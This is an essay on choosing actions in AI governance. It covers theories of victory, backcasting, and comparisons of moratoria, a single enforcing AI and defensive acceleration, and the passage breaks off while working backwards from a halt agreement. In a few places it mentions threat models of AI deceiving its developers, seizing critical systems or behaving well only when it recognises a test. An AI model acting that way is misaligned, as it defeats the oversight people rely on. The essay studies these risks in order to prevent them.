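# Choosing actions in AI governance: working backwards from a theory of victory, building influence first, and keeping many pathways open

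## Two ways of deciding what to do now

AI governance is the set of norms, laws, policies and institutions, inside and outside government, that shape the effects of artificial intelligence on society. One part of the field deals with catastrophes such as AI systems escaping human control, a war starting over AI, or a small group using AI to take lasting power. People who work on these dangers have to commit money and careers now, possibly years before anyone can tell which treaty, law or technical method will matter. Broadly, they can decide what to do in two ways. *Working backwards* means describing how the problem might end well and reasoning from there to the present. *Working forwards* means taking the opportunities available now, building influence, and deciding later what to use it for.

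Suppose a funder can afford only one of two grants, both for work that real funders support. One, a verification grant, would pay engineers and arms-control specialists to find out how states could check compliance with an international agreement on AI, for instance how an inspector could tell that a data centre is not training a model above an agreed size. The other, a fellowship grant, would place capable people in government offices that deal with technology and security.

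The case for the verification grant starts from an outcome in which the world avoids catastrophe because the major powers agree to limit the most dangerous AI development. The agreement would last only if each government could check on the others, since a state that suspects its rival of cheating has a strong reason to cheat first. Checking requires methods that inspectors can trust and that the inspected state will tolerate. Such methods could take years to develop, so someone should start now. Each step depends on the one before it, so the research may achieve very little if the powers never come near an agreement or if the world becomes safe by some other route.

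The case for the fellowships contains no such picture. Officials will make many of the decisions that matter, whatever those turn out to be, and will probably make better ones if they understand AI. It takes years to earn enough standing for colleagues to listen, so the funder puts people in place now and leaves open what they should push for. Luke Muehlhauser gave roughly this advice in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), when he led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. He recommended building credibility over years of service and using it once the right aims are clearer. The fellowships can still be useful if a particular treaty collapses, but they can fail in other ways. Fellows may leave government, take on the outlook of their office, or reach a senior post and find that nobody has worked out what to ask for.

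### The terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Matthijs Maas, 2023) collects several definitions of the term, ranging from software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster to AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. Anyone planning around a forecast of transformative AI needs to know which definition the forecaster used.

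*Existential security* is a state in which the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory* (Convergence Analysis, 2024) takes this as the central goal of AI governance. It argues that the risk must be negligible because any steady risk adds up. If the risk were 1 percent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of getting through a century would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, and the chance of getting through five centuries would be below 1 percent.

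An *endgame* is the secure state that a plan aims at. A *theory of victory* is an endgame together with a plausible account of how to reach it. In a nuclear example from the same essay, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had much the same endgame but very different theories of victory. In 1945 Russell wanted an international authority with sole control of atomic weapons, and he thought the United States could use its brief monopoly to force other countries to accept one, by war if necessary. Einstein also wanted the weapons under a world government, but he rejected preventive war as the way to get there.

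An *intermediate goal* falls between a broad aim, such as reducing the risk of an AI accident, and a particular intervention. The think tank Rethink Priorities used this definition in its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, run in late 2022, and gave developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines as an example from global health. For the funder, preventing catastrophe is the broad aim, a working verification method is the intermediate goal, and the grant is the intervention.

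*Influence* here means a lasting ability to affect decisions about AI. It can come from official position, expertise, credibility, relationships, money or public support. A person can have influence before deciding how to use it, which is why it appeals to people who are unsure what to do.

These people lack *strategic clarity*, which means knowing enough about how AI will develop, and about what would help, to tell which intermediate goals are worth pursuing. Even when a goal looks achievable, it can be unclear whether achieving it would do good or harm, as Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) described. For example, tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might lower the risk of catastrophe, or it might raise the risk by giving an advantage to developers in countries with weaker safety standards. A year later Muehlhauser wrote that he had spent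 hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little consensus, even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. This is one person's account from 2021, but he was looking for good answers to fund and so had a strong reason to notice one.

Clarity has several components, and different research supplies each of them. Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a literature review, sorts the field's work in a way that makes them visible:

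- an account of the problem, covering when and in what form advanced AI arrives, who builds it, how hard it is to control, and what conditions any regulation will meet
- knowledge of the options: who can shape AI, what levers they hold, and how others might influence their use of those levers
- a way to set priorities among the options, which requires some view of what solving the problem would look like

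A theory of victory belongs to the last of these, and it depends on the other two. Someone who knows every lever still cannot rank them without a picture of success, and even with a vivid picture, they may rank them wrongly and with great confidence if they understand the technology poorly. Comparing rival theories is another component, because work that supports one can undercut another.

A funder may have enough clarity to act even when others in the field disagree. Muehlhauser says that Open Philanthropy did not require expert consensus before committing large sums to a goal, though he did take the lack of consensus as a sign that the underlying questions were hard to resolve. The field as a whole may not need agreement either, as long as groups with different plans avoid wrecking each other's work.

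### Threat models and theories of change

Two related ideas are easy to confuse with a theory of victory. One is a *threat model*. Convergence Analysis's *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an earlier post in the same series, defines threat models as descriptions of existential catastrophes and the last steps that lead to them. For example, a threat model could describe an AI that deceives its developers and then takes control of critical systems, or a terrorist group that uses AI to design a pathogen.

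Convergence Analysis argues that the field has mostly worked from threat models and would do better with positive goals, because bringing about one outcome is generally easier than avoiding many. It compares this to chess, where a beginner can memorise one sound arrangement of pieces instead of a separate answer to every opening trap. The analogy makes the method look better tested than it is, because players have tried chess openings over many games and nobody has yet been through a transition to transformative AI. The essay makes a stronger point about coherence, that a measure against one threat may worsen another. For example, putting all advanced AI development into a single guarded national project could make theft harder but would give enormous power to whoever ran it.

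A theory of victory also can't replace threat models. To call an endgame secure, someone has to check that it blocks each known way of failing. For example, an international ban on large training runs has to work even if a signatory tries to train in secret, and the verification grant is meant to address that problem.

A *theory of change* describes how one organisation's work has effects. For the fellowships, it might be that a stipend lets an engineer take a government post, the engineer drafts better advice on AI, and a minister acts on it. All of this could happen and still add little to safety, if the advice concerned something unimportant. Verification research might also be essential to a sound theory of victory and still have no theory of change, if the researchers publish in places no negotiator reads. Writers on AI governance do not always separate the two terms. Maas discusses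 theories of victory under the general heading of theories of change, so a reader has to check whether a document describes one organisation's effects or how the world as a whole becomes safe.

### From nuclear strategy to AI

The phrase "theory of victory" comes from military strategy. A prominent early use is Colin Gray's *Nuclear Strategy: The Case for a Theory of Victory* (1979), written while Americans were arguing over SALT II, an arms-control treaty with the Soviet Union. Gray questioned the value of negotiating over weapons, or of evaluating them, without a settled idea of what the forces were for. He warned that if deterrence failed, the president would have to surrender or fight on without a clear strategy. He reasoned backwards from the end of a war, arguing that planners have no grounds for choosing weapons or targets unless they have an idea of how the war should finish and what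 the balance of power should look like afterwards.

Many people found the idea repellent when Gray applied it to nuclear war, since they doubted that such a war could have a winner, but the concept remained in use. *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (2020), Brad Roberts's study of American rivalry with Russia and China, gives the clearest account of what it adds to ordinary strategy. American war colleges teach strategy as the matching of ends (the outcome wanted), ways (the course of action) and means (the tools). A plan can list all three without explaining why the action should produce the outcome. The theory of victory is that explanation. Roberts calls a strategy without one "a loose collection of initiatives and misplaced hope," and he insists that planners write theirs down because nobody can test an assumption that stays implicit.

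His demand applies easily to AI governance, but the word "victory" fits less well. Some military writers prefer "theory of success" because they think national strategy seldom aims to defeat an adversary. Roberts keeps "victory" for his own subject because he believes Russia and China have framed their conflicts with the United States as zero-sum. By that reasoning, "theory of success" would suit most of AI governance better, since an AI system beyond anyone's control would threaten every state at once. People in the field adopted "theory of victory" anyway, and a newcomer can easily take it to mean a contest that one country wins.

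The term "theory of victory" came into wider use in AI governance in 2022. *Strategic perspectives on long-term AI governance* (Maas, 2022) set out fifteen perspectives, giving the theory of victory, assumptions, historical analogies and recommended actions for each. In October and November of that year, Rethink Priorities sent a survey to 229 people it thought knowledgeable, and 107 replied. It asked respondents for their theory of victory, meaning their main high-level plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI and get good outcomes that last. It also asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible intermediate goals.

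In 2024, an essay by Convergence Analysis narrowed the concept of a theory of victory. The survey's definition had required good outcomes, but the essay's endgame is existential security alone, with human flourishing left for later generations to work out. The essay also required, among other things, that a theory be plausible and make clear what people should do. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues have since mapped nine "strategic visions" in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance: Mapping Pathways to Victory*, which BlueDot's AI governance course assigns in its unit *The Proposal Landscape* under the heading "Visions of Victory".

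### Mixing the methods, and how many pathways to keep

Organisations tend to fall somewhere between working backwards and working forwards. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen describe the grantmaking of Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. They value research on mechanisms for international coordination, which is close to the verification grant, and they support fellowships that lead to careers in government offices, nonprofits and AI companies. They present this as testing several theories of change and adapting to what they learn.

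A single programme can also mix the methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* introduces fellows who will each develop a policy proposal, such as independent assessment of the partners that the US government trusts with frontier AI. The fellows gain experience and contacts whether or not their proposals are adopted, but by writing them they already commit to views about what would help.

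Mixing the two approaches is practical because each needs the other. A verification method is useless until someone with influence proposes it in negotiations, and a well-placed official can achieve little without knowing what to ask for. The distinction still matters when a funder chooses between grants, because the two kinds call for different evidence. For a verification grant, the funder should ask whether an agreement is at all likely and whether the lack of verification is what is preventing it. For fellowships, it should ask where past fellows are now and whether anyone listens to them.

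Both methods raise the question of which *pathway* to pursue, meaning a line of work that would help bring about one theory of victory. Nobody yet knows which pathway is right, and the answer seems to depend on facts that are still in dispute. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three broad strategies and finds that the best choice depends on how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to align (to make it reliably do what its designers intend). Cooperative development does best if there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy. A bid by one group of states for a decisive lead becomes more viable if time is short and cooperation is unlikely, though the strategy itself carries the most risk. A global moratorium may become necessary if alignment is very hard, but it is the least feasible option.

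Delaney and colleagues judge that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all of their nine visions, while widening the American lead over China looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. Convergence Analysis suggests preferring actions that support several theories of victory at once and, where few such actions exist, committing fully to one theory or a small compatible group. A funder still has to decide how many pathways to keep open, and for how long. Keeping several open preserves the chance to choose later with better information, but it also divides researchers among them, in a field that Berger and Oehlsen describe as severely short of talent.

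## Writing down a theory of victory and testing it

A theory of victory is much easier to criticise once someone has written it down, and a page or two is usually enough. The first part of the document should describe the endgame in enough detail that a reader could tell whether the world had reached it: who may build powerful AI, what stops everyone else, and who can change the rules later. The second part should describe the route there, including who has to do what. The endgame needs to be tested for safety and the route for credibility, because a theory can pass one test and fail the other.

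The funder considering the verification grant might write something like this invented draft. In the endgame, developers train AI systems above an agreed size only in data centres open to foreign inspectors, and member governments reconsider the limit every five years. On the route there, engineers first develop inspection methods. The United States and China then test the methods at a few data centres and sign a treaty, and other states join because they cannot otherwise buy advanced chips.

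Convergence Analysis supplies criteria for judging a draft like this. The endgame must be secure and keep humanity's options open. The route to it must be plausible and specific enough to act on. The theory must also work across the different ways AI might develop.

### Testing the endgame

A steady risk of 1 percent a year fails the test of security, since it means about a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over a century ($1-0.99^{100}$). If the chance of catastrophe is $p$ every year, the chance of at least one in $t$ years is $1-(1-p)^t$.

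Convergence Analysis asks for an expected time to failure of several hundreds or thousands of years. This standard is weaker than it seems, because it allows a risk of catastrophe in the first century that is hard to call negligible. If the annual risk is a constant $p$, the expected time to failure is $1/p$ years. An expected time of 300 years therefore means a 28 percent chance of catastrophe in the first century, and 1,000 years means almost 10 percent.

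A stricter standard would require the risk to keep falling, but a constant risk is fine if it is low enough. At one in a million a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.01 percent over a century and 1 percent over ten thousand years, and people would do better to spend their effort on other dangers. A falling risk can be much worse. If the risk starts at 1 percent a year and halves every decade (again, invented figures), the total chance of catastrophe levels off at about 18 percent, with about three quarters of that in the first twenty years. A draft should therefore state how much total risk it accepts and over what period.

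A constant risk of one in a million would be too small to measure, so nobody could know whether they had achieved it. Over time, inspectorates also lose funding and governments lose interest, so a plan that relies on vigilance should explain what will keep people vigilant after the first hundred years.

The endgame also has to leave humanity's choices open. Convergence Analysis would reject a future that is safe from extinction but permanently dystopian, or even permanently mediocre, because it wants people to have time to work out what relationship with AI they want. This can conflict with security, since whatever lets people correct a mistake also lets them abandon a good arrangement. In the invented treaty, the five-yearly review would let governments raise the limit because safety research justified it, or because of commercial pressure. A permanent limit, however, could deprive humanity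 of advanced AI's help in protecting against nuclear, biological and climate risks. Between two endgames that are equally safe from AI, Convergence prefers the one that brings those benefits sooner.

### Testing the route

Convincing every major AI company to stop developing advanced AI immediately and voluntarily is an implausible route, according to Convergence Analysis. Hoping that an unforeseen technical barrier will halt progress gives nobody anything to do. Most drafts fail less obviously, because each step looks possible on its own but the plan needs all of them to succeed.

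For example, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists seven things that an American project racing to build superintelligence would have to do: keep its lead over other countries, keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any limits of hardware or software, avoid building misaligned systems, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and avoid a power grab at home. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80 percent chance of success and that the seven are independent. The project would then succeed about 21 percent of the time ($0.8^7$). They are probably not independent, since a project careful enough to prevent theft may also be careful about alignment, so the combined chance could be higher. Listing the conditions still helps a critic find the one that most needs defending.

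A theory of victory also has to work if its writer is wrong about how AI develops. Corin Katzke, in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, argues that neither expertise nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions about AI, and recommends scenario planning as a complement. This means testing the theory against several scenarios, each with its own assumptions about things like how soon transformative AI arrives, how fast it improves after that, and how hard it is to align. Four such variables with three settings each produce 81 scenarios, so a planner has to pick the few in which the theory looks most likely to fail.

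Convergence Analysis expects a robust theory to be a set of conditionals that give an endgame and a strategy for each scenario. That makes robustness too easy to claim, because conditionals are only useful if people can tell which scenario they are in early enough to act. They may not be able to tell in time how hard alignment is. A capable system might behave well only because it recognises a test, which would make alignment look easy for a while even if it is hard.

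### A moratorium

The essay applies these criteria to three theories of victory. In one, an international agreement indefinitely prevents AI development beyond some threshold. If everyone complied, the endgame would be secure because nobody would build the dangerous systems. The agreement would also leave choices open, since people could keep using weaker AI and lift the ban once they had good safeguards.

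The theory assumes that governments will give up a technology that promises military advantage and great wealth, and that they can check whether others have done so. International agreements have a mixed record. Convergence Analysis notes that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have largely worked since the Cold War, except with North Korea, while disarmament has gone less well. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, its later comparison of three strategies, rates bans on biological weapons as more successful than those on nuclear or chemical weapons, and bans on human cloning as more successful still. But cloning people offers a state no military advantage and little money, so the nuclear cases are probably the better guide.

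The weakest point is how long the ban has to last. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips for the same capability, so a limit on computing power gradually stops working. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted governments to track every AI training chip (GPU) sold, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and keep lowering the cap. If algorithms improved for long enough, the cap would eventually cover personal computers, and a ban on large data centres would become control over almost all computing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also proposes restricting the publication of algorithmic improvements and steering key researchers towards safer work. Both would keep the limit effective for longer, but inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can track the spread of ideas.

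In the online discussion of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a sceptic asked how a long pause could be viable when one actor might break it and compliance is hard to verify. The reply was that it depends on how many actors could do something dangerous, how hard it would be for them, and how easily others could detect them. Better algorithms worsen all three, which is a reason to treat a moratorium as a way to gain time. Barnett and Scher favour a moratorium but list as one drawback that it is not a complete strategy. They leave open what should follow it, though they mention a single collaborative project like CERN, the European physics laboratory. By the same reasoning, the funder's invented treaty has no real endgame until someone writes down what people will do with the time it gains.

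A partly successful moratorium could be worse than none. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* warns that if a moratorium slowed only the most cautious developers, they would lose the lead they need to build defences.

### A single AI that enforces security

The second theory is an "AI leviathan", Convergence Analysis's term for one well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that stops anyone else from building a rival. The first developer might create it alone, or several powers might create it together to escape a dangerous competition. It would ease the moratorium's enforcement problem because the enforcer would be far more capable than anyone trying to cheat.

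This theory assumes that somebody can control such a system and will use it well. The essay acknowledges that the plan is underspecified. Nobody has settled who should build the enforcer, when it should get its powers, or how it would represent humanity's collective interests. A mistake could be permanent, and a permanent mistake would fail the test of leaving choices open. Samuel Hammond, who has written a series of essays on the idea, argues for a "bounded" leviathan that humans still control, but malicious or foolish people could then try to seize control of it.

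Convergence Analysis also gives a mistaken rule for when not to attempt the leviathan. It rejects the leviathan if the first transformative AI is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of bad goals is 30 percent and the chance of a successful moratorium is 20 percent. Under this rule, we would reject the leviathan even though it would turn out well 70 percent of the time and the moratorium only 20 percent. We should instead compare the chance of bad goals with the chance that the moratorium fails, which here is 80 percent.

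Even the corrected rule leaves out what happens after a failure. If humanity succeeded some other way after half of all failed moratoriums, the moratorium route would lead to success 60 percent of the time (20 percent plus half of 80). An AI with bad goals and overwhelming power would probably allow no second attempt. Including these second attempts makes the comparison much closer, and the result depends mostly on how likely humanity is to recover from a failed moratorium.

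### Defence that outpaces offence

The third theory is *defensive acceleration*, a term introduced by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Governments and companies would use AI to advance defences such as cybersecurity, pandemic protection and safety research faster than technologies that help attackers. In the endgame, defence stays permanently ahead of attack. This leaves choices open because some technologies would be delayed until defences against them were ready, but none would be ruled out forever.

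The theory assumes that people can tell in advance which technologies favour defence, but often they cannot. It also assumes that someone will pay to develop defensive technologies. Since companies seeking profit have no reason to favour defence, Convergence Analysis looks to governments to fund research, offer financial incentives and ban some offensive technologies. If rival countries also have to slow their offensive work, the plan faces the same coordination problem as a moratorium.

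Defensive acceleration is weakest on security. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* gives a more general reason. The whole of society usually has to adopt a defence, by legal and voluntary means, while a single attacker only needs the technology to be mature. Even with a good defensive lead, there would therefore be some chance each year that an attack succeeds, and that chance accumulates over time. The original essay suggests that defensive acceleration may work better alongside another theory, such as a moratorium, than by itself.

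### The wider range of proposals

Barnett and Scher, who belong to MIRI's technical governance team, sort the possibilities by how governments respond to advanced AI. In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and later probably use them for a halt that could last decades. They could build the off switch without first agreeing that a halt is necessary. In a *US National Project*, the American government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI development worldwide. *Light-Touch* resembles the present, with companies making most of the decisions. In *Threat of Sabotage*, rival powers keep each other's AI weak by threatening to disrupt any project that goes too far. They rate the four scenarios on four kinds of risk:

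| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are subjective and depend on how each scenario comes about. A halt deserves its low rating for risk of war only if the major powers agree to it. Yudkowsky wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and a halt that rested on such threats would look more like Threat of Sabotage. Similarly, MIRI considers the risk of lock-in relatively low if many countries build the off switch together, and more severe if the halt comes after one country has won a race.

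Two of the scenarios are hard to see as endgames. Barnett and Scher have found no credible account of how Light-Touch could remain stable, since they expect governments to step in as AI becomes militarily and economically important. Threat of Sabotage requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists out but open enough for rival states to watch and disrupt them. The rivals must also be able to act before anyone gains a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher think this is feasible while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change.

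Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divide the options more finely, into nine visions that differ in how far governments get involved, how centralised AI development becomes, and how the major powers deal with each other. They subjectively rate each vision on its feasibility and its effect on three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war arising from competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. They don't include misuse by terrorists, which is one of the two risks on which Light-Touch does worst in MIRI's table. A vision with little government control could therefore look better in one analysis than in the other just because the analysts counted different dangers. A funder using either set of ratings should check the dangers it covers against the funder's own threat models.

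The nine visions also depend on different answers to factual questions, such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change the balance of power between states. Someone with firm views on those questions can rule out several visions quickly. Feasibility is harder to settle. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) considered a non-proliferation regime, a regime based on verification, and an international monopoly on AI. They concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible, but that some policies would be useful under all three.

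### How timelines and alignment difficulty change the choice

The three strategies in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* roughly match the three theories of victory. Cooperative development relies on defensive technology, strategic advantage relies on a single dominant project, and a global moratorium relies on stopping AI development. The strategies are nearer-term than the theories, and the paper does not claim that carrying one out would guarantee existential security.

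They call alignment easy if current training methods are enough, moderate if techniques that are still experimental would work, and very hard if it needs fundamentally new approaches or is impossible. Timelines run until AI can fully replace a human remote worker. Simplified, their preferences are:

| Time until transformative AI | Easy alignment | Moderate alignment | Very hard alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
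| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with stronger oversight, or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

Cooperation works better with more time because laws, defensive tools and trust develop slowly. When time is short, a single well-guarded project becomes more attractive, provided it can align what it builds. If nobody can align such systems, it makes no difference who builds them first, and only stopping development helps. The authors also favour a moratorium if timelines are extremely short, even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse. Writing in 2024, they gave 2027 as an example of an extremely short timeline.

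The table explains much of the disagreement with MIRI. Barnett and Scher think that dangerous systems may arrive in the 2020s and that alignment may take decades of research, which puts them in the top-right cell. Someone who accepted their description of the four scenarios but thought alignment was only moderately hard could reasonably reject their conclusion that only a halt is acceptable.

The table, however, assumes that all three strategies are feasible, so a planner must also consider how likely each is to be adopted. The paper separately rates cooperative development the easiest to bring about and a moratorium the hardest. Governments also have the least time to negotiate a moratorium in the cell where it is most needed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a moratorium would cut the risk of catastrophe by 60 percentage points but has a 5 percent chance of adoption, while a cooperative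 measure would cut it by 10 points and has a 50 percent chance. If neither would be adopted without the planner's work, working for the moratorium reduces the risk by an expected 3 points, and working for the cooperative measure reduces it by 5. If a disaster made governments more willing to act and raised the moratorium's chance to 20 percent, the expected reduction from working for it would rise to 12 points.

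How easily governments can change course also matters. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* argues that they can tighten cooperative development into a moratorium or abandon it for a race, but would find a race very difficult to call off. They could move from a moratorium back to cooperative development, but AI might then advance very suddenly if chips had kept improving in the meantime. The paper therefore suggests cooperative development as the default under uncertainty, where circumstances allow it.

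### The atomic bomb as a test case

The closest thing to a test of this method comes from nuclear weapons, because several people proposed endgames for them before the arms race began. The physicist Niels Bohr tried to get the United States and the Soviet Union to reach an understanding that would prevent the race. According to Convergence Analysis, he interested President Roosevelt, but a meeting with Winston Churchill went badly and Roosevelt deferred to Churchill. Bohr's plan depended on very few leaders, so Churchill's refusal was enough to end it.

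Bertrand Russell's 1945 plan was more detailed. He wanted an international authority to take over all uranium supplies, existing bombs and bomb factories, with enough armed force to protect them. To get there, the United States would insist that every country disarm except itself and its close allies, who would have to share military secrets. If this took one or two wars, Russell expected them to be brief.

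The plan does well on some of the criteria, since it specified exactly what the American government should do, and an authority with sole control of the weapons might have been secure. It did poorly on robustness because it could work only while the American monopoly lasted. Russell himself expected other countries to start making bombs before long, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The plan's plausibility depended on an easy victory, which Albert Einstein disputed. He pointed out that no military leader had suggested that the United States could force a Soviet surrender without a costly ground invasion. Even a victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and Americans policing the Soviet Union for generations.

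Einstein proposed offering the Soviet bloc a place in a world federation. If it refused, he hoped time and events would change its policy. Edward Teller, later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, similarly thought a world government could start without the Soviet Union and patiently win it over. Both plans avoided a preventive war, but neither man explained in much detail why Soviet leaders would change their minds.

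The criteria capture the main weaknesses of these plans, although Convergence Analysis wrote them knowing how things had turned out. They would have been less useful for judging the alternatives. Einstein argued for world government partly by elimination, since he believed that preventive war and a world of nuclear-armed states would both inevitably lead to a war that destroyed civilisation. Several states did acquire nuclear weapons, but nobody has used one in war since 1945. Deterrence is still not an endgame, because it relies on leaders behaving rationally. Eighty years is also weak evidence of safety, since a steady risk of 1 percent a year would have left about a 45 percent chance of getting this far. But Einstein was too sure that the options he rejected would end in disaster. Barnett and Scher favour a halt partly because every other scenario looks unacceptable, so their case also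 depends on good forecasts for the scenarios they reject.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that change the test. It has many peaceful uses, so governments and companies would give up more by banning it. Thieves can copy a trained model, so it could spread much faster than a bomb. On the other hand, AI developers may have to worry that a system will escape their control, which countries that built nuclear bombs did not. If so, even a government that wants an advantage over its rivals has a reason to hold back.

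### Planning without past cases

Strategists planning for something unprecedented study the parts of the plan that have a history. Some critics reject theories of victory for AI because military ones come from studying what worked and failed in past wars, and nobody has been through a transition to transformative AI. They are right that no one can calculate how often a moratorium on such AI succeeds. But Colin Gray applied the idea to a war between nuclear superpowers, which nobody had fought either. For the funder's hypothetical treaty, strategists can study, for example, how inspectors have caught cheating in other arms-control agreements and how well export controls have kept advanced chips from targeted countries.

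Games can partly make up for the missing history. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on four years and 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants act out possible AI futures. In these sessions, AI races were destabilising and international cooperation was crucial for reducing catastrophic risks. The evidence is weak because it comes from the facilitators' own experience and because the designers' assumptions about AI shape what players can do. A game cannot establish that a route would work, but it can reveal a step that people refuse to take. If players representing governments kept declining to open their data centres to inspectors, for example, the funder would know which part of its draft to work on first.

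## Working backwards from the outcome to present-day actions

To turn a written theory of victory into grants and jobs, a planner starts with the last step and asks what must happen before it. The planner repeats the question for each answer until they reach something a particular person could start this year. Energy planners have used this method, called *backcasting*, since the 1970s, and transport planners since the late 1980s. Their studies show which parts of the process planners tend to skip.

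### Backcasting

John Robinson introduced the term "backcasting" in *Energy backcasting* (1982). Forecasters usually extend current trends to find the most likely future. This is little help to a government that wants to break with those trends, as many did after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Robinson drew on studies of "soft energy paths" by Amory Lovins and others, which started from a desirable energy system and examined how a country could reach it.

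He later proposed a general version, in *Futures under glass* (1990), for changes that take 20 to 100 years. Geurs and van Wee (2004), in *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making*, summarise it in seven steps:

1. Decide what the analysis is for, and what period and area it covers.
2. Turn the goals into targets, with numbers where possible.
3. Describe the present system and what drives it.
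4. State the assumptions about things outside the plan's control, such as economic growth or fuel prices.
5. Develop the scenario, including its midpoints as well as its end.
6. Work out which policies, institutions and changes in behaviour it would require.
7. Assess its effects, compare them with the targets, and revise the earlier steps until everything is consistent.

Geurs and van Wee used this method to ask how the Netherlands could cut carbon dioxide emissions from transport to 80 percent below their 1990 level by 2030. They concluded that this would require much faster technological development, strict changes in behaviour and international changes in economic structure. They also criticised Robinson's method, and most studies like it, for neglecting the order and timing of events. Replacing all of a country's vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft takes at least 15 to 30 years, so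 a policy that began in 2020 could not have met the 2030 target, however good it was. A plan can be unachievable even if each step is possible, because the steps may take longer than the time available.

Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, argue that backcasting studies often connect only loosely to present policy, because researchers have written much more about visions of the future than about choosing what to do first. Wilson and colleagues would treat that choice as an ordinary decision, in which participants agree on their objectives, think of several policies that might serve them, and compare the policies against those objectives. Applied to AI, this means that "develop verification" is too vague to be the end of the exercise. The funder needs two or three specific projects to compare.

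Some backcasting studies sketch a path forwards from the present with the endpoint in mind, rather than working backwards, and may then include only the steps that already look feasible. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet advises planners to explore a range of possible futures first, so that the desired future is not simply a projection of the present. Even a careful backcast is better for generating ideas than for proving anything. It can show what an outcome would require, but someone still has to judge how likely those things are.

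### From a distant target to current policy

According to *A practical guide to long-term planning*, by an adviser to British officials, long-term plans almost always start with a broad vision and a few targets 10 to 30 years ahead. More detailed targets cover the next several years, and implementation plans cover the present. Governments and businesses rarely set targets more than about 30 years ahead.

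British climate policy is a good example of working backwards from an outcome. *Q&A* (Evans, 2026), an explainer on the country's latest emissions limit, describes the stages. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 by 463 votes to 5, and in 2019 the government amended it to require net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The Act also requires governments to set *carbon budgets*, which are legal limits on emissions over five-year periods. An independent Climate Change Committee advises on each limit, and after Parliament approves one, the government must publish a plan for meeting it.

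The seventh budget covers 2038 to 2042 and limits emissions to 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 87 percent below 1990 levels. Miliband (2026), then energy secretary, called it the next interim target on the way to net zero. The plan for the previous budget is more concrete, as it should be for a nearer period. Under it, about a third of homes would have heat pumps by 2035, and about half of the cars on the road would be electric. Fewer than 2 percent of homes have a heat pump now, which makes it easy to see how far current policy has to go.

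The stages have not ensured that the government does what its targets require. CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042* reported that the House of Commons approved the seventh budget by 238 votes to 94 on 24 June 2026. Parliament received the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) on the same day. According to Gulf News' *UK must speed up switch to electric to hit climate goals*, the Committee judged that plans that were credible or carried only some risk covered about 58 percent of the emissions cuts needed for the 2030 target. Carbon Brief noted that the government had no plan for 17 percent of the cuts.

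The stages did let outsiders notice the gap and act on it. Environmental groups challenged two earlier delivery plans in the High Court and won, which led to the plan that the government published in October 2025. Someone planning an AI treaty could do the same by writing down what should exist in two years and in five, and asking a person who did not write the plan to check.

The comparison has limits, because a country that makes half of its planned emissions cuts still gets a good part of the benefit. A halt on dangerous AI development could fail completely even if governments controlled most of the world's AI chips, because someone could train a dangerous system on the rest. Partial success is worth much less in a plan like that, so the weakest step matters more.

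### A halt agreement, worked backwards

Suppose the desired outcome is that governments have stopped dangerous AI development everywhere and can keep it stopped for as long as safety research requires. This is one of four scenarios Barnett and Scher describe, and the one they focus on most in their catalogue of about 400 research questions.

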